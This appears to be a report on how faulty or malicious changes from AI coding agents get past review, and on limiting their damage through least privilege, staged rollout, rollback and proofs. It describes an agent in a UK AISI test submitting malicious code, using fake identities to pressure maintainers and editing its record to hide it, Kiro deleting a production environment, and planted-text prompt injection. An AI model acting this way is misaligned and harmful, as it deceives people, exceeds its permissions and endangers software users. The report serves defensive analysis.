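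AI reviewers are also more likely to miss bugs that people miss. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught and 35.8% of those that people had missed. If the misses were independent, these two rates would be about equal. Together, the human reviewers and Opus 5 found 82.1% of the bugs, rather than the roughly 86% expected if their misses were independent. Both combined figures depend on the benchmark's design, which fixed the human detection rate at 50%.

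Even with that much overlap, an AI reviewer can add a lot. If it caught 64.2% of the 15 defects that escape in the invented example, about five would remain, fewer than before the team doubled its output. This estimate is optimistic because the rate comes from open-source projects, the scanner may already have caught the easier defects, and somebody has to act on the reviewer's comments. The benchmark also contains only bugs that people eventually found. It may never include a flaw like the one in the invoice export, which works correctly for every honest customer.

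The gain disappears if the AI reviewer replaces the human one. On the same benchmark, the share of bugs missed would rise from 17.9% with both reviewers to 28.1% with Opus 5 alone. The human reviewers were also much better than the AI at spotting code that would be hard to maintain. Yang and colleagues would accept AI review without a human reviewer only for narrow changes where a mistake would matter little, and Pereira and colleagues advise against letting AI reviewers decide what to merge.

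## Documented harm from mistakes, outside manipulation and agents' own actions

Experiments can show that harmful changes get past reviewers and scanners, but only real incidents can show how often such changes have hurt anyone. For each incident, it matters whether an agent wrote the change, whether a person approved it, whether it reached production, and what harm followed. Public records rarely include all four details.

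Harm most often comes from an agent's mistake, but an outsider may also manipulate the agent or the people who review its work. In July 2026, an agent itself tried to get malicious code accepted.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

The best-known public count of such mistakes comes from the Vibe Security Radar, a project of Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab). "Vibe coding" means having an AI write software from plain-language requests, often without reading the result. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, wanted to count real vulnerabilities because nobody else was.

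The lab collects security advisories from public databases, finds the commit that fixed each vulnerability, and searches the project's history for the commit that introduced it. If that earlier commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address, the lab flags the case. AI agents with access to the repository then examine the cause and judge whether AI-generated code contributed.

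Suppose the online shop's code were public and somebody reported the flaw in its invoice export. The fix would add an ownership condition to the line that fetches the invoice. The project's history would show that the coding agent's commit added that line, and the case would be counted because the commit carried the agent's name.

The lab traced 6 CVEs to AI tools in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* adds about 18 from seven months of 2025, bringing the total to 74. It rates 14 of the 74 as critical and 25 as high severity. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* dates the total to 20 March, so the March figure doesn't cover the whole month.

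The latest total on Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is 78 vulnerabilities, 43 of them rated critical or high, with coverage ending on 24 March 2026. Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, an Italian article published after mid-July, gives the same total and end date, so the count probably doesn't cover the months since.

Several entries resemble the invoice export. Some versions of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, checked a list of permitted users against display names, which users can change, instead of fixed IDs. Two other versions let everyone in if the list was empty. To catch either mistake, a reviewer would have to ask who controls a display name, or what an empty list should mean.

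The radar lists each flaw's severity and the tool involved, but not whether a person reviewed the change. A CVE also does not show that an attacker used the flaw. Zhao says the vulnerabilities his team found "lead to breaches", but Georgia Tech's article does not name any.

### Why the count is neither complete nor a rate

The true number of AI-written vulnerabilities is almost certainly higher than 78. Copilot's inline suggestions leave no signature, and developers can remove the signatures that other tools leave. OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories and, according to Zhao, relies heavily on AI-written code, but his team could confirm only about 20 cases in that project. Many vulnerabilities never receive a public identifier. The radar's method also starts from a fix, and it had one for only roughly 11,000 (24%) of the 46,831 advisories it scanned.

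Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that the real number is probably five to ten times what the lab detects, or 400 to 700 cases. The estimate is an extrapolation from projects like OpenClaw, and nobody has checked it independently. OpenClaw may also be unusual, since it supplied more than a quarter of the 74 confirmed cases.

The count is a lower bound only if the confirmed cases are correct, and tracing a vulnerability to its origin is difficult. A common method is to find who last edited the lines that a fix changes. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) notes that tools using this method have difficulty identifying the right commit, and that AI agents are more accurate but still make mistakes.

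The method can miss an agent's mistake or attribute a person's mistake to an agent. When the shop's agent wrote a login limit but never connected it, the fix was a new line, so there was no old line to trace. If an agent reformats a faulty line that a person wrote years ago, the history lists the agent as the line's last author. The lab's final verification step should catch some of these errors, but an AI model performs it, and the lab warns that its results may contain mistakes.

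*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for agent involvement in commits that fix published vulnerabilities, treats an agent's signature on a commit as evidence that the agent took part, not as proof that it wrote the code. Wiz blamed Copilot for the flaw in Snowflake's workflow because of one such signature, a co-author line.

Dividing 78 by 46,831, which gives 0.17%, doesn't measure the share of vulnerabilities that AI tools cause. Zhao rejected this use of the figures in an email to The Register, because failing to detect AI in the other cases doesn't mean people wrote the code. Many advisories also concern code that is older than any coding agent. A meaningful rate would be the number of flaws in agents' code divided by the amount of code agents wrote, compared with the same figure for people.

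Nobody knows exactly how much code agents write either. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found almost 2.2 million commits by Copilot's agent, Claude Code and Google's Jules, and its figure for Claude Code is a minimum. Use was also growing quickly. Zhao put Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits at over 4% in a single month. The rise from 6 CVEs to 35 may therefore reflect more AI-written code rather than worse code. The counts may also understate the problem, because they include a flaw only after someone has found, fixed and published it, which can take years.

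The same census also contains contrary evidence: agents' commits precede later bug fixes by people less often than chance would predict. If agents were filling projects with bugs, their commits would be expected to precede such fixes more often. The researchers think the main reason for the result is that developers give agents a lot of bug-fixing and maintenance work, and they call the measure indirect. It relies on the same kind of uncertain tracing as the radar and misses every bug that nobody has noticed. The 78 CVEs and the census are not enough to determine whether agents have made software less secure overall.

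### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not complete purchases, check their accounts or see prices. Amazon said an erroneous "software code deployment" was involved. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting four high-severity incidents on the retail site in one week.

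The Financial Times had seen a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages, according to a copy of its report on SoylentNews. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. It did not specify the incidents. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes had been deleted before the meeting.

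Business Insider linked one of the incidents to Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. It also quoted Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who ran the meeting, as promising "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that "none involved AI-written code". In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

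The two accounts are partly compatible. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if the AI wrote none of the code. Amazon's denial also covers only a few outages within about a week, while the note described a trend that began in the third quarter of 2025. But the accounts contradict each other on the sign-off rule. Only Amazon has the records that could show who wrote the code behind each outage, so these outages cannot count as documented harm from an agent's approved change.

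Amazon's version is still relevant to least privilege because the tool needed only to read a wiki and answer a question, yet its answer affected the shop when an engineer with wider permissions acted on it. The tool therefore had authority, through the engineer, to cause an effect that its own permissions did not allow. Amazon argues that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let an engineer's error spread further than it should have.

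### The Kiro disruption

In an incident three months earlier, an agent had permissions broad enough to do damage. In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. According to the Financial Times, engineers had allowed Amazon's Kiro coding tool to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

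Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It argues the same thing could have happened with any other developer tool or by hand.

That is true of the misconfigured role, but if the Financial Times is right about what Kiro did, the interruption required both permission to delete the environment and the tool's decision to delete it. A cautious engineer with the same role might have repaired the environment in place.

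Neither account mentions a pull request. Kiro could carry out the deletion directly, which places it in the set *P* in the earlier formula, so a correctly limited role would have prevented it. Amazon's later safeguards included mandatory peer review for production access, which involves a second person before anyone can take such an action. The same measures would not have stopped the shop's invoice export.

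### Hostile contributors and planted text

The best precedent for a contributor gaining trust in order to abuse it involves people rather than coding agents. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent useful contributions to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed the project's overstretched maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in February and March 2024, released two versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way for its creator to run commands on other people's machines.

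Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in late March 2024 by investigating why remote logins had become about half a second slower, rather than by reviewing the change. By then, the two affected versions had reached mostly test and development editions of Linux, and few stable ones.

Least privilege offered little protection in this case, because a maintainer needs permission to publish releases. Code review also offered little, because the attacker held both of the keys that Saltzer and Schroeder would have given to different people. The attacker had spent more than two years earning that position.

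An agent could build trust for such an operation much faster than a person could. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an account called Kai Gritun, run by an AI agent, that copied popular repositories in bulk and submitted fixes to them. The article compares this to the trust-building behind the xz backdoor and estimates that a person would need months to build a similar reputation. The fixes were technically correct, so the comparison applies only to the method. But a maintainer who reviews a familiar contributor's changes less carefully, as happened with the Linux 6.15 patch, may be relying on a record that an agent built in days.

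There seems to be no well-documented public case in which text planted by an outsider led a coding agent to write a harmful change that people then approved and merged. In one of the closest cases, described by Parkinson and colleagues, a malicious instruction in a public repository made an agent leak private repositories, causing harm without a merge. In another, a wave of hidden commands was posted to GitHub in September 2026, but Radware could not tell whether they had altered any code.

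The absence of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Defences such as removing hidden text from issues may be working, and attackers may have easier options, but a successful attack would also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake. The merged commit would carry the agent's usual signature, and the attacker could delete the planted text. Anyone who later traced the vulnerability would probably record it as an agent's error, as researchers using the Georgia Tech lab's method would.

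### An agent that pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code

In July 2026, an agent tried to get malicious code into somebody else's project without any attacker directing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was comparing two simulated computer networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. It gave the agents a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

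In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and used fake identities to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with software to reach its users.

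Reuters (2026) later identified the project as myNetwork, a network-scanning program, and reported that the first person to object was Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student with no role in the project. Demir was looking for open-source work to improve his chances of an internship. He warned on the project's page that the pull request contained malware, and two accounts run by the agent insisted that he was wrong. He began to doubt himself, but he checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by the warning. The project's creator then rejected the update "for security reasons".

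Both limits worked in this case. The agent had no more permissions in the project than any other GitHub user, so it could only propose a change and argue for it, and someone with the power to reject the change did so. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several of the cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Maintainers of small projects cannot rely on a stranger happening to read the right pull request.

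AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agent did not break out of its sandbox. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. The prompt error cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

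Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and a separate investigation by AISI (2026), both published on 23 October, examine why Mythos 5 acted as it did. Kumari summarises the findings in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the original session, the model began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after being told its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model frequently reasoned that real targets were simulated.

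The 83% applies to an agent that has already failed at its task and reached one particular point in a session, so it is not the chance that Mythos 5 would attack a project during ordinary work. The replays make it less likely that the original attack was a freak event, and they suggest that models differ greatly in how they respond to the same situation.

Kumari lists cases before the attempt on myNetwork in which AI systems reached real services or infrastructure during cybersecurity tests. One involved Mythos 5 and a malicious package, and Anthropic analysed that incident in September.

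### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did an agent write the change? | Did a person approve it? | Did it reach production? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 CVEs on Georgia Tech's list, to March 2026 | An AI tool contributed, according to the lab | Not recorded | Generally yes, in published software | Vulnerabilities, but the list records no resulting breaches |
| Amazon's retail outages, March 2026 | Disputed, and Amazon says no | Not public | Yes, for the six-hour outage | Nearly six hours without purchases |
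| Kiro, December 2025 | The agent reportedly acted directly, without a pull request | Engineers let it act, but no review of a change is reported | Yes | 13-hour interruption of one service in one region |
| xz backdoor, 2024 | No known agent involvement | The attacker was a maintainer | Mostly test and development systems | No confirmed break-ins |
| AISI's test agent, July 2026 | Yes | No, the maintainer refused | No | None found |

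None of these cases involved a documented serious loss from an agent-written change that a person was recorded as approving. A model wrote the Linux 6.15 patch, a maintainer approved it and it was released, but it caused no known harm.

This may mean that such losses are rare, or that they seldom become public, since companies have little reason to explain how their private code failed. Most of the evidence comes from open-source projects, where outsiders can read the history. A company that discovers a leak like the one from the invoice export might have to tell customers that somebody saw their data, but it could leave out who or what wrote the faulty line.

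*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* recommends a standard label in each commit to show AI involvement, similar to the line contributors already use to certify where their code came from. The label would help establish authorship if people left it in place. It would not show how carefully anyone read the change or whether a person would have done better.

### Accident and intent

An accidental flaw and a planted one can consist of the same lines, but reviewers are less likely to catch the planted one. Suppose there are several kinds of flaw. Let *q*<sub>*i*</sub> be the share of accidental flaws that are of kind *i*, and *m*<sub>*i*</sub> the probability that every check misses a flaw of that kind. The share of accidental flaws that get through is an average:

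*m*<sub>accident</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *q*<sub>*i*</sub> *m*<sub>*i*</sub>

An author who wants a flaw to get through, and who knows what reviewers overlook, can choose the kind that they miss most often:

*m*<sub>intent</sub> = max<sub>*i*</sub> *m*<sub>*i*</sub>

In the first experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers initially missed one kind of flaw 35% of the time and the other 79%. If accidents produced the two kinds equally often, reviewers would miss 57% of them. Someone inserting a flaw deliberately would choose the second kind, and reviewers would miss 79%. Detection rates measured on ordinary mistakes therefore overstate how well review works against someone trying to get past it.

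Ordinary development also filters which flaws reach a reviewer. GitHub's agent tries to fix the problems its own tests and scans find, so the flaws that remain are mostly ones those checks cannot detect. But this filtering only removes flaws, and it does not favour those a human reviewer will miss.

A deliberate author can also try repeatedly. If each project had a 90% chance of refusing a malicious change, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 projects would accept it is:

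1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%

In practice the attempts are not independent, because once somebody recognises an attack, they can warn other projects and the platform can close the accounts, as GitHub did with the AISI agent's fake personas. An honest agent that makes a mistake doesn't face these penalties and will submit another pull request the same day.

After the merge, an accidental flaw may sit unnoticed for years, and it does no harm if nobody ever finds it. But someone who plants a flaw knows where it is and presumably has a use for it.

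In publicly documented cases so far, mistakes are much more common than deliberate attempts by agents to cause harm, and the AISI agent failed to get its malicious code merged. Reviewers can also detect some deliberate attempts from behaviour outside the code. The xz attackers and the AISI agent both used extra accounts to pressure a maintainer, a tactic reviewers can learn to distrust. Changes that contain mistakes come without this pressure, and often have a clear description and passing tests.

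## How to limit the damage an approved change can do

After a faulty change passes review, the harm it does depends on what the running code can access, how many customers it serves and how quickly the team can undo the change. The team can control all three without knowing about the fault.

### Estimating the damage

If a fault harms some share of the requests that reach the new code, the damage is roughly:

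*D* = *v* × *f* × *t* + *L*

Here *v* is the number of requests per hour that reach the new code, *f* is the share of those requests that the fault harms, and *t* is the number of hours until the team reverses the change. *L* is the harm that a reversal can't undo, such as the loss of deleted records or the spread of stolen data.

In an invented case, a shop handles 1,000,000 requests an hour and a new release mishandles 1 in 1,000 of those it receives. Leaving out *L*, the damage is:

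| Share of traffic on the new release | Time until reversal | Requests harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 1% | 6 hours | 60 |
| 100% | 30 minutes | 500 |
| 100% | 6 hours | 6,000 |

Starting with 1% of traffic divides the damage by 100, and reversing the release after 30 minutes divides it by another 12. Neither reduces *L* much. A single request that deletes the order table does more harm than 6,000 pages that fail to load, so the shop also needs to limit what one request can do.

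### Least privilege for the running service

The service's permissions limit what any merged change can do. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, AWS (2021) recommended giving each software component its own identity, denying access by default, and authorizing each request between services separately. It also advised comparing the permissions a system holds with those it uses, and removing the unused ones.

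The shop could run its exports as a separate service, with a database account that can only read invoices. An SQL injection flaw in the export code could then expose invoices but not change prices or read customers' passwords. The account would still need access to every customer's invoices, so these permissions can't stop one customer from getting another's.

Each separate service is one more thing to deploy and monitor. Removing unused permissions is also risky, since a month of logs won't include a permission that the shop needs only for its annual tax report. When such a report fails, somebody may fix it by granting far more permissions than it needs.

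### Ownership rules in the database

A finer limit is possible if the database itself checks who owns each row. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the shop could write:

```
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_invoices ON invoices
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('shop.customer_id')::int);
```

At the start of each request, the shop's login code passes the logged-in customer's identity to the database. The database applies the condition in the last line to every query on the invoice table, even if the query's author didn't consider ownership. If the login code hasn't supplied a customer, the query fails, in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

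The rule is easy to set up wrongly. PostgreSQL doesn't apply it to administrators or, by default, to the account that owns the table, so a service that connects as the owner gets no protection. Many services also reuse a database connection for one customer after another. If the login code doesn't set the customer each time, one customer's request may run with the previous customer's access. An agent could also defeat the rule by writing code that takes the customer's number from the web address. The rule doesn't cover copies of the invoices in a cache or a search index.

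This also adds some work, because accountants and overnight reports need accounts with different rules. A mistake in a rule usually makes rows disappear without an error message, which is confusing to debug. An agent can edit the files that contain the rules, so changes to those files should also need an owner's approval.

### Isolation of packages and modules

The shop could run its spreadsheet library in a separate process with no database password, no network access and a memory limit, so that the library can't use all of the service's permissions. The export code would send the library one customer's rows and receive a finished file. A malicious release could still corrupt the file or hide something harmful in it, but it could not query the database or send data to an attacker.

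Running code in a separate process with limited access works well for a library that turns data into a file, but it is impractical for a web framework that handles every request, because the framework needs most of the program's access. Passing data between processes also takes time, and somebody has to maintain the boundary.

Isolation can also separate groups of customers. Cloudflare runs independent copies of its Workers system for different groups, including one copy only for customers on the free plan, who receive updates first. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are sets of data centres that can fail without affecting other zones, and avoids changing more than one zone in a region at the same time. If copies of a system share a database, a fault in one copy can still corrupt data that all of them use.

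### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, also called a canary release, the team sends a small share of traffic to the new version. A monitoring system compares that traffic with the rest, and the team continues only if the new version does about as well as the old one. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guide to running large services, bases this precaution on Google's experience that most incidents start with the release of a new program or configuration.

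In the chapter's example, a new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests. The error rate across the whole service is only 1%, which an operator might mistake for ordinary errors. Monitoring each version separately makes the 20% failure rate obvious.

Google recommends comparing a few measures that reflect what users experience, perhaps a dozen at most. Error codes and response times are the best measures for a website. Processor use is less suitable because it varies for many harmless reasons, and operators may start to ignore a test that raises false alarms. The rollout must also last long enough to receive a representative mix of requests. A fault that appears only under heavy load won't show up in a rollout at a quiet hour.

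Staged rollouts need to cover configuration as well as code. Cloudflare had two global outages, in November and December 2025, after configuration changes that reached its whole network at once. The company has since built Snapstone, which releases configuration changes in stages and automatically reverses them if the network's health gets worse. Cloudflare says a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

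Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens uses staged rollouts for over 80% of its service releases. They recommend the practice as a lightweight safeguard as AI writes more code. According to Google Cloud, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases, a type of staged rollout, can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that staged rollouts don't catch most faults.

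### Faults that a small rollout misses

Five harmed requests are few enough to miss. Suppose 1 in 200 of the shop's requests fails for unrelated reasons, such as dropped connections. A 1% rollout for 30 minutes covers 5,000 requests, of which about 25 would fail anyway. The new fault raises the total to about 30, which is within the normal variation of about five in either direction.

We can estimate how many requests the fault harms before it stands out. Let *b* be the ordinary failure rate. After *n* requests, the fault has caused about *n* × *f* extra failures, while the ordinary failures vary by about √(*n* × *b*). If the team reacts when the extra failures are *z* times that variation, the number of harmed requests by then is:

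*n* × *f* = *z*² × *b* / *f*

With *z* = 3, this comes to 45 harmed requests out of 45,000. A 1% rollout would take four and a half hours to receive 45,000 requests, while a full release would take less than three minutes.

Starting small reduces the harm done while the team reacts to such a fault, but not the harm done before the fault becomes visible, because the formula doesn't include the size of the rollout. If reversing the change takes another 30 minutes, the fault harms 5 more requests in the 1% rollout and 500 more in the full release. A small rollout also keeps a control group for comparison. After a full release, the team can only compare results from before and after it, which Google considers risky because traffic changes so much over time.

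The same arithmetic makes staged rollouts much less useful to a small business. A shop with 1,000 requests an hour would send ten an hour to a 1% rollout and need about six months to collect 45,000. It could use a larger share, but that would expose more of its customers to the change.

A rollout may also leave out the customers who would reveal the fault. Suppose an export is too slow only for the shop's 30 wholesale customers, who have tens of thousands of invoices each. If the shop picks 1% of customers at random, the chance that the rollout includes none of the 30 is:

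0.99<sup>30</sup> ≈ 74%

Some faults cause no errors until a particular event triggers them. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to the system that checks whether customers are within their usage limits. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the release went out region by region, but the faulty code never ran during the rollout because only a certain policy change could trigger it. That change came two weeks later, on 12 June, according to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, and many of Google's cloud products began returning errors.

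A dormant vulnerability is similar, except that the trigger is an attack. An ownership rule in the database would have contained the invoice leak, because a search for a stranger's invoice would have found nothing. A staged rollout probably would not have contained it, because the export runs without errors even when someone uses it to steal invoices. Google notes that its estimate of a canary's benefit covers only availability and leaves out incidents such as data leaks.

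### Feature switches and automatic rollback

A feature switch, or feature flag, is a setting that turns part of a program on or off while it runs. AWS describes how a team can deploy code with a feature off, turn the feature on for some or all customers, and turn it off again if there is trouble, without replacing the program. This shortens *t* from the time it takes to deploy to the time it takes to change a setting. Google's report on the June outage lists the missing feature flag among the change's faults.

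A switch helps only if somebody put the new code behind it. Agents and people are both more likely to use a switch for a new feature than for a small correction, although a correction can also break things. Old switches accumulate, and ten on/off switches allow 1,024 combinations, most of which nobody has tested. Switches can also be turned off by mistake. This happened in May 2025 during a configuration change to Google's service for renting virtual machines, and the disruption lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes, according to Google Cloud's incident report (2025).

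Automatic rollback restores the previous version when error rates or response times pass a set limit after a release. An article by Amazon engineer Clare Liguori, included in the AWS comments, describes pipelines that do this for application code, configuration and infrastructure. Most deployments at Amazon therefore run without anyone watching them. Reviewers there also have to consider whether the team can safely reverse a change, and some teams include this question in a checklist.

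Rolling back a change doesn't undo what the code has already done, such as sending emails or invoices. The old version may also be unable to read data written by the new one, so AWS tests whether the two can run side by side before a release reaches production. If the release also fixed a vulnerability, rolling it back may reintroduce that vulnerability.

*WhatsCode* (2025), an account of AI coding tools at WhatsApp, recommends graduated rollback designed for AI-generated changes and records of which code came from AI, so that engineers can trace incidents quickly. It recommends these measures because AI-generated code can pass basic checks and still contain logic errors that appear only under specific run-time conditions. Automatic rollback is least reliable for these errors, because the conditions may not arise until the rollout is over and several later releases depend on the faulty one.

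### Deletion that can be undone

The shop can make *L* smaller for deletions by separating the request to delete something from its removal. When a customer deletes an order, the service only marks the row with the date. A separate program, with a different database account, removes rows that have been marked for 30 days. The service's account can't delete anything, so if a faulty change marked every order in the table, the shop could restore them all by clearing the marks.

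This helps only if someone notices the deletion within the 30 days. If a change wrongly marks only orders from inactive customers, the shop might not notice in time. The marks also don't protect against a change that overwrites prices or addresses. To recover those, the shop would need earlier versions of each row or a backup.

Keeping deleted data takes up storage, and every query has to exclude the rows marked as deleted. An agent that omits this condition could show customers orders they had deleted. The shop can enforce the condition in the database, as with ownership. It may also have a legal duty to erase personal data on request, so it can't delay deletion indefinitely.

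### Machine-checked proofs of stated properties

A test checks a few inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. For the invoice export, the property to prove might be:

For every customer *c* and invoice number *n*, if export(*c*, *n*) returns an invoice *i*, then owner(*i*) = *c*.

Someone writes this property in a formal language, such as the one used by the proof assistant Lean, together with a description of the program. A person or an agent then supplies a proof, and a small program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows. If the pipeline requires an accepted proof, the original export cannot merge, because the property is false for it.

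This suits coding agents in that the checker examines the proof no matter who wrote it, so the team doesn't have to trust the agent's reasoning or read a long argument. A reviewer can concentrate on the property, which is a single sentence here, and on whether the formal description matches the real program.

But somebody must first think of the property, as with a test or a scanner rule. The proof above doesn't rule out an export that is slow, shows the wrong total, or returns nothing to anybody. It also depends on the database recording the right owner and the login code identifying the right customer. An agent that can edit the property could weaken it until the proof succeeds, so changes to the property need an owner's approval too.

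Keeping proofs up to date takes a lot of work when code changes weekly, and most web applications use languages and frameworks with little support for proofs. A team would benefit more from proving properties of a small, stable component that many others depend on, such as the function that decides who may see which records. The team would then need another control, such as a database rule, to stop code from bypassing that component.

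### Deployment stability as AI use rises

If output grows faster than checking, more faults should reach production. The longest-running survey evidence comes from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. TechTarget reports that in DORA's 2024 survey of about 3,000 people, every 25% increase in an organisation's AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% decrease in delivery stability. The 2025 survey used a different scale, so the sizes of the two effects are hard to compare, but Google Cloud (2025) reports that the relationship was still negative. It attributes this to a growing volume of changes at organisations without strong automated testing, version control and quick feedback.

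In these surveys, stability measures how often releases go wrong. DORA used to calculate it by combining the share of deployments that fail with the time to restore service, but in 2024 it moved restoration time to another category and added the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs (RedMonk, 2025). We can therefore infer little about *v* or *t* from a fall in stability. A company could have twice as many failed releases but less total damage if each one reached only 1% of its customers.

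Other figures come from companies that sell tools to address the problem. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes newer data from 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. In a survey of 700 engineers and managers by Harness (2026), teams that used AI coding tools several times a day reported taking 7.6 hours on average to resolve production incidents, compared with 6.3 hours for weekly users. By the formula above, the same fault would do about 21% more damage in the longer time. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, in which AI-generated code had close to twice as many critical problems at run time as human code that colleagues had reviewed.

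None of these surveys can separate the effects of AI from the effects of shipping faster. Harness also found that 45% of the heaviest users deployed daily or more often, compared with 15% of weekly users. Teams that deploy that often probably differ in other ways, including how complicated their systems are.

CircleCI (2026), which runs pipelines for other companies, draws on records of nearly 28 million pipeline runs in September 2025. On the main branch, only 70.8% of runs succeeded, the lowest rate in five years, and recovery from a failure took 72 minutes on average, according to Thoughtworks, which sponsored the report. A failed run often means that a test stopped a bad change before it reached anyone, so these figures don't measure outages.

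The best evidence on production code is more favourable to AI. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, analysed changes at Google between April 2025 and April 2026, when the AI-generated share of code rose from 29% to 69%. Google's tools record which characters come from AI as the developer works, so the researchers didn't have to guess from signatures. In C++, engineers reverted AI-generated changes about 0.9 times as often as human ones, even though the AI-generated changes were larger. Before release, the AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human ones and received 1.9 times as many review comments that the author had to resolve.

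Tran and colleagues conclude that Google's reviewers and automated checks catch the fatal errors, and that the lasting problem is higher resource use. Functions written mostly by AI grew to use about 5% more computing power and 8% more memory than comparable human-written ones. A canary release that follows Google's own advice and ignores processor use would not detect this.

The result is reassuring for a company with checks like Google's, but weaker evidence for a company without them. It covers only one language at one company, and it combines agents' work with suggestions that a developer accepted a line at a time. The comparison of revert rates also doesn't adjust for differences between the tasks. As with the earlier revert figures, a low rate doesn't rule out undetected faults. Still, Google's experience makes it hard to argue that more AI-written code must mean more broken releases.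 Faros AI's results could come from companies that produced more code than their checks could handle, which is also DORA's explanation.

### What the controls cost in speed

Companies adopt coding agents largely to deliver software faster, but several of these controls slow delivery by design. A typical AWS pipeline starts each stage on a single machine or a similarly small unit, then waits at least an hour. It also waits at least 12 hours after the first wave of regions and two to four hours after each later one, according to an AWS description that Graphite quotes. A pipeline with five waves, each with its own one-machine stage, would therefore take at least 25 hours to deploy a change that an agent might have written in ten minutes.

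A long rollout delays each change without necessarily reducing the number that a team can ship. In Liguori's account, developers merge a change and go on to the next task without waiting for the rollout to finish. Releases can also overlap. Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of its Workers system in one week, often with several under way at the same time.

There is a limit to the overlap, though. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because two can distort each other's results and the people on call may lose track of what is running. A team that follows this advice and lets each canary run for 12 hours can make two releases a day. If it merges 20 changes a day, each release contains ten. If 2% of changes are defective, the chance that a release contains at least one defective change is:

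1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 18%

If agents triple the team's output, each release contains 30 changes and the chance of a rollback rises to 45%. Each rollback also removes about 29 good changes. The team would have to shorten its canaries, split its product into parts it can release separately, or accept slower delivery.

Any waiting period causes a problem for security fixes, because delaying a fix while attackers are exploiting the flaw adds to the damage. Most teams therefore need a faster route for emergencies, but people under pressure will be tempted to use it for other changes too.

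Relying on human review instead of these controls has drawbacks too. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes thorough human review of all AI-generated code as unlikely at the current volume. In Faros AI's data, the median time pull requests spent in review rose by 441%, while the number merged without any review rose by 31%. In *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), Harvey, who leads DORA, wants engineering leaders to move past code review as a bottleneck while also making delivery more stable.

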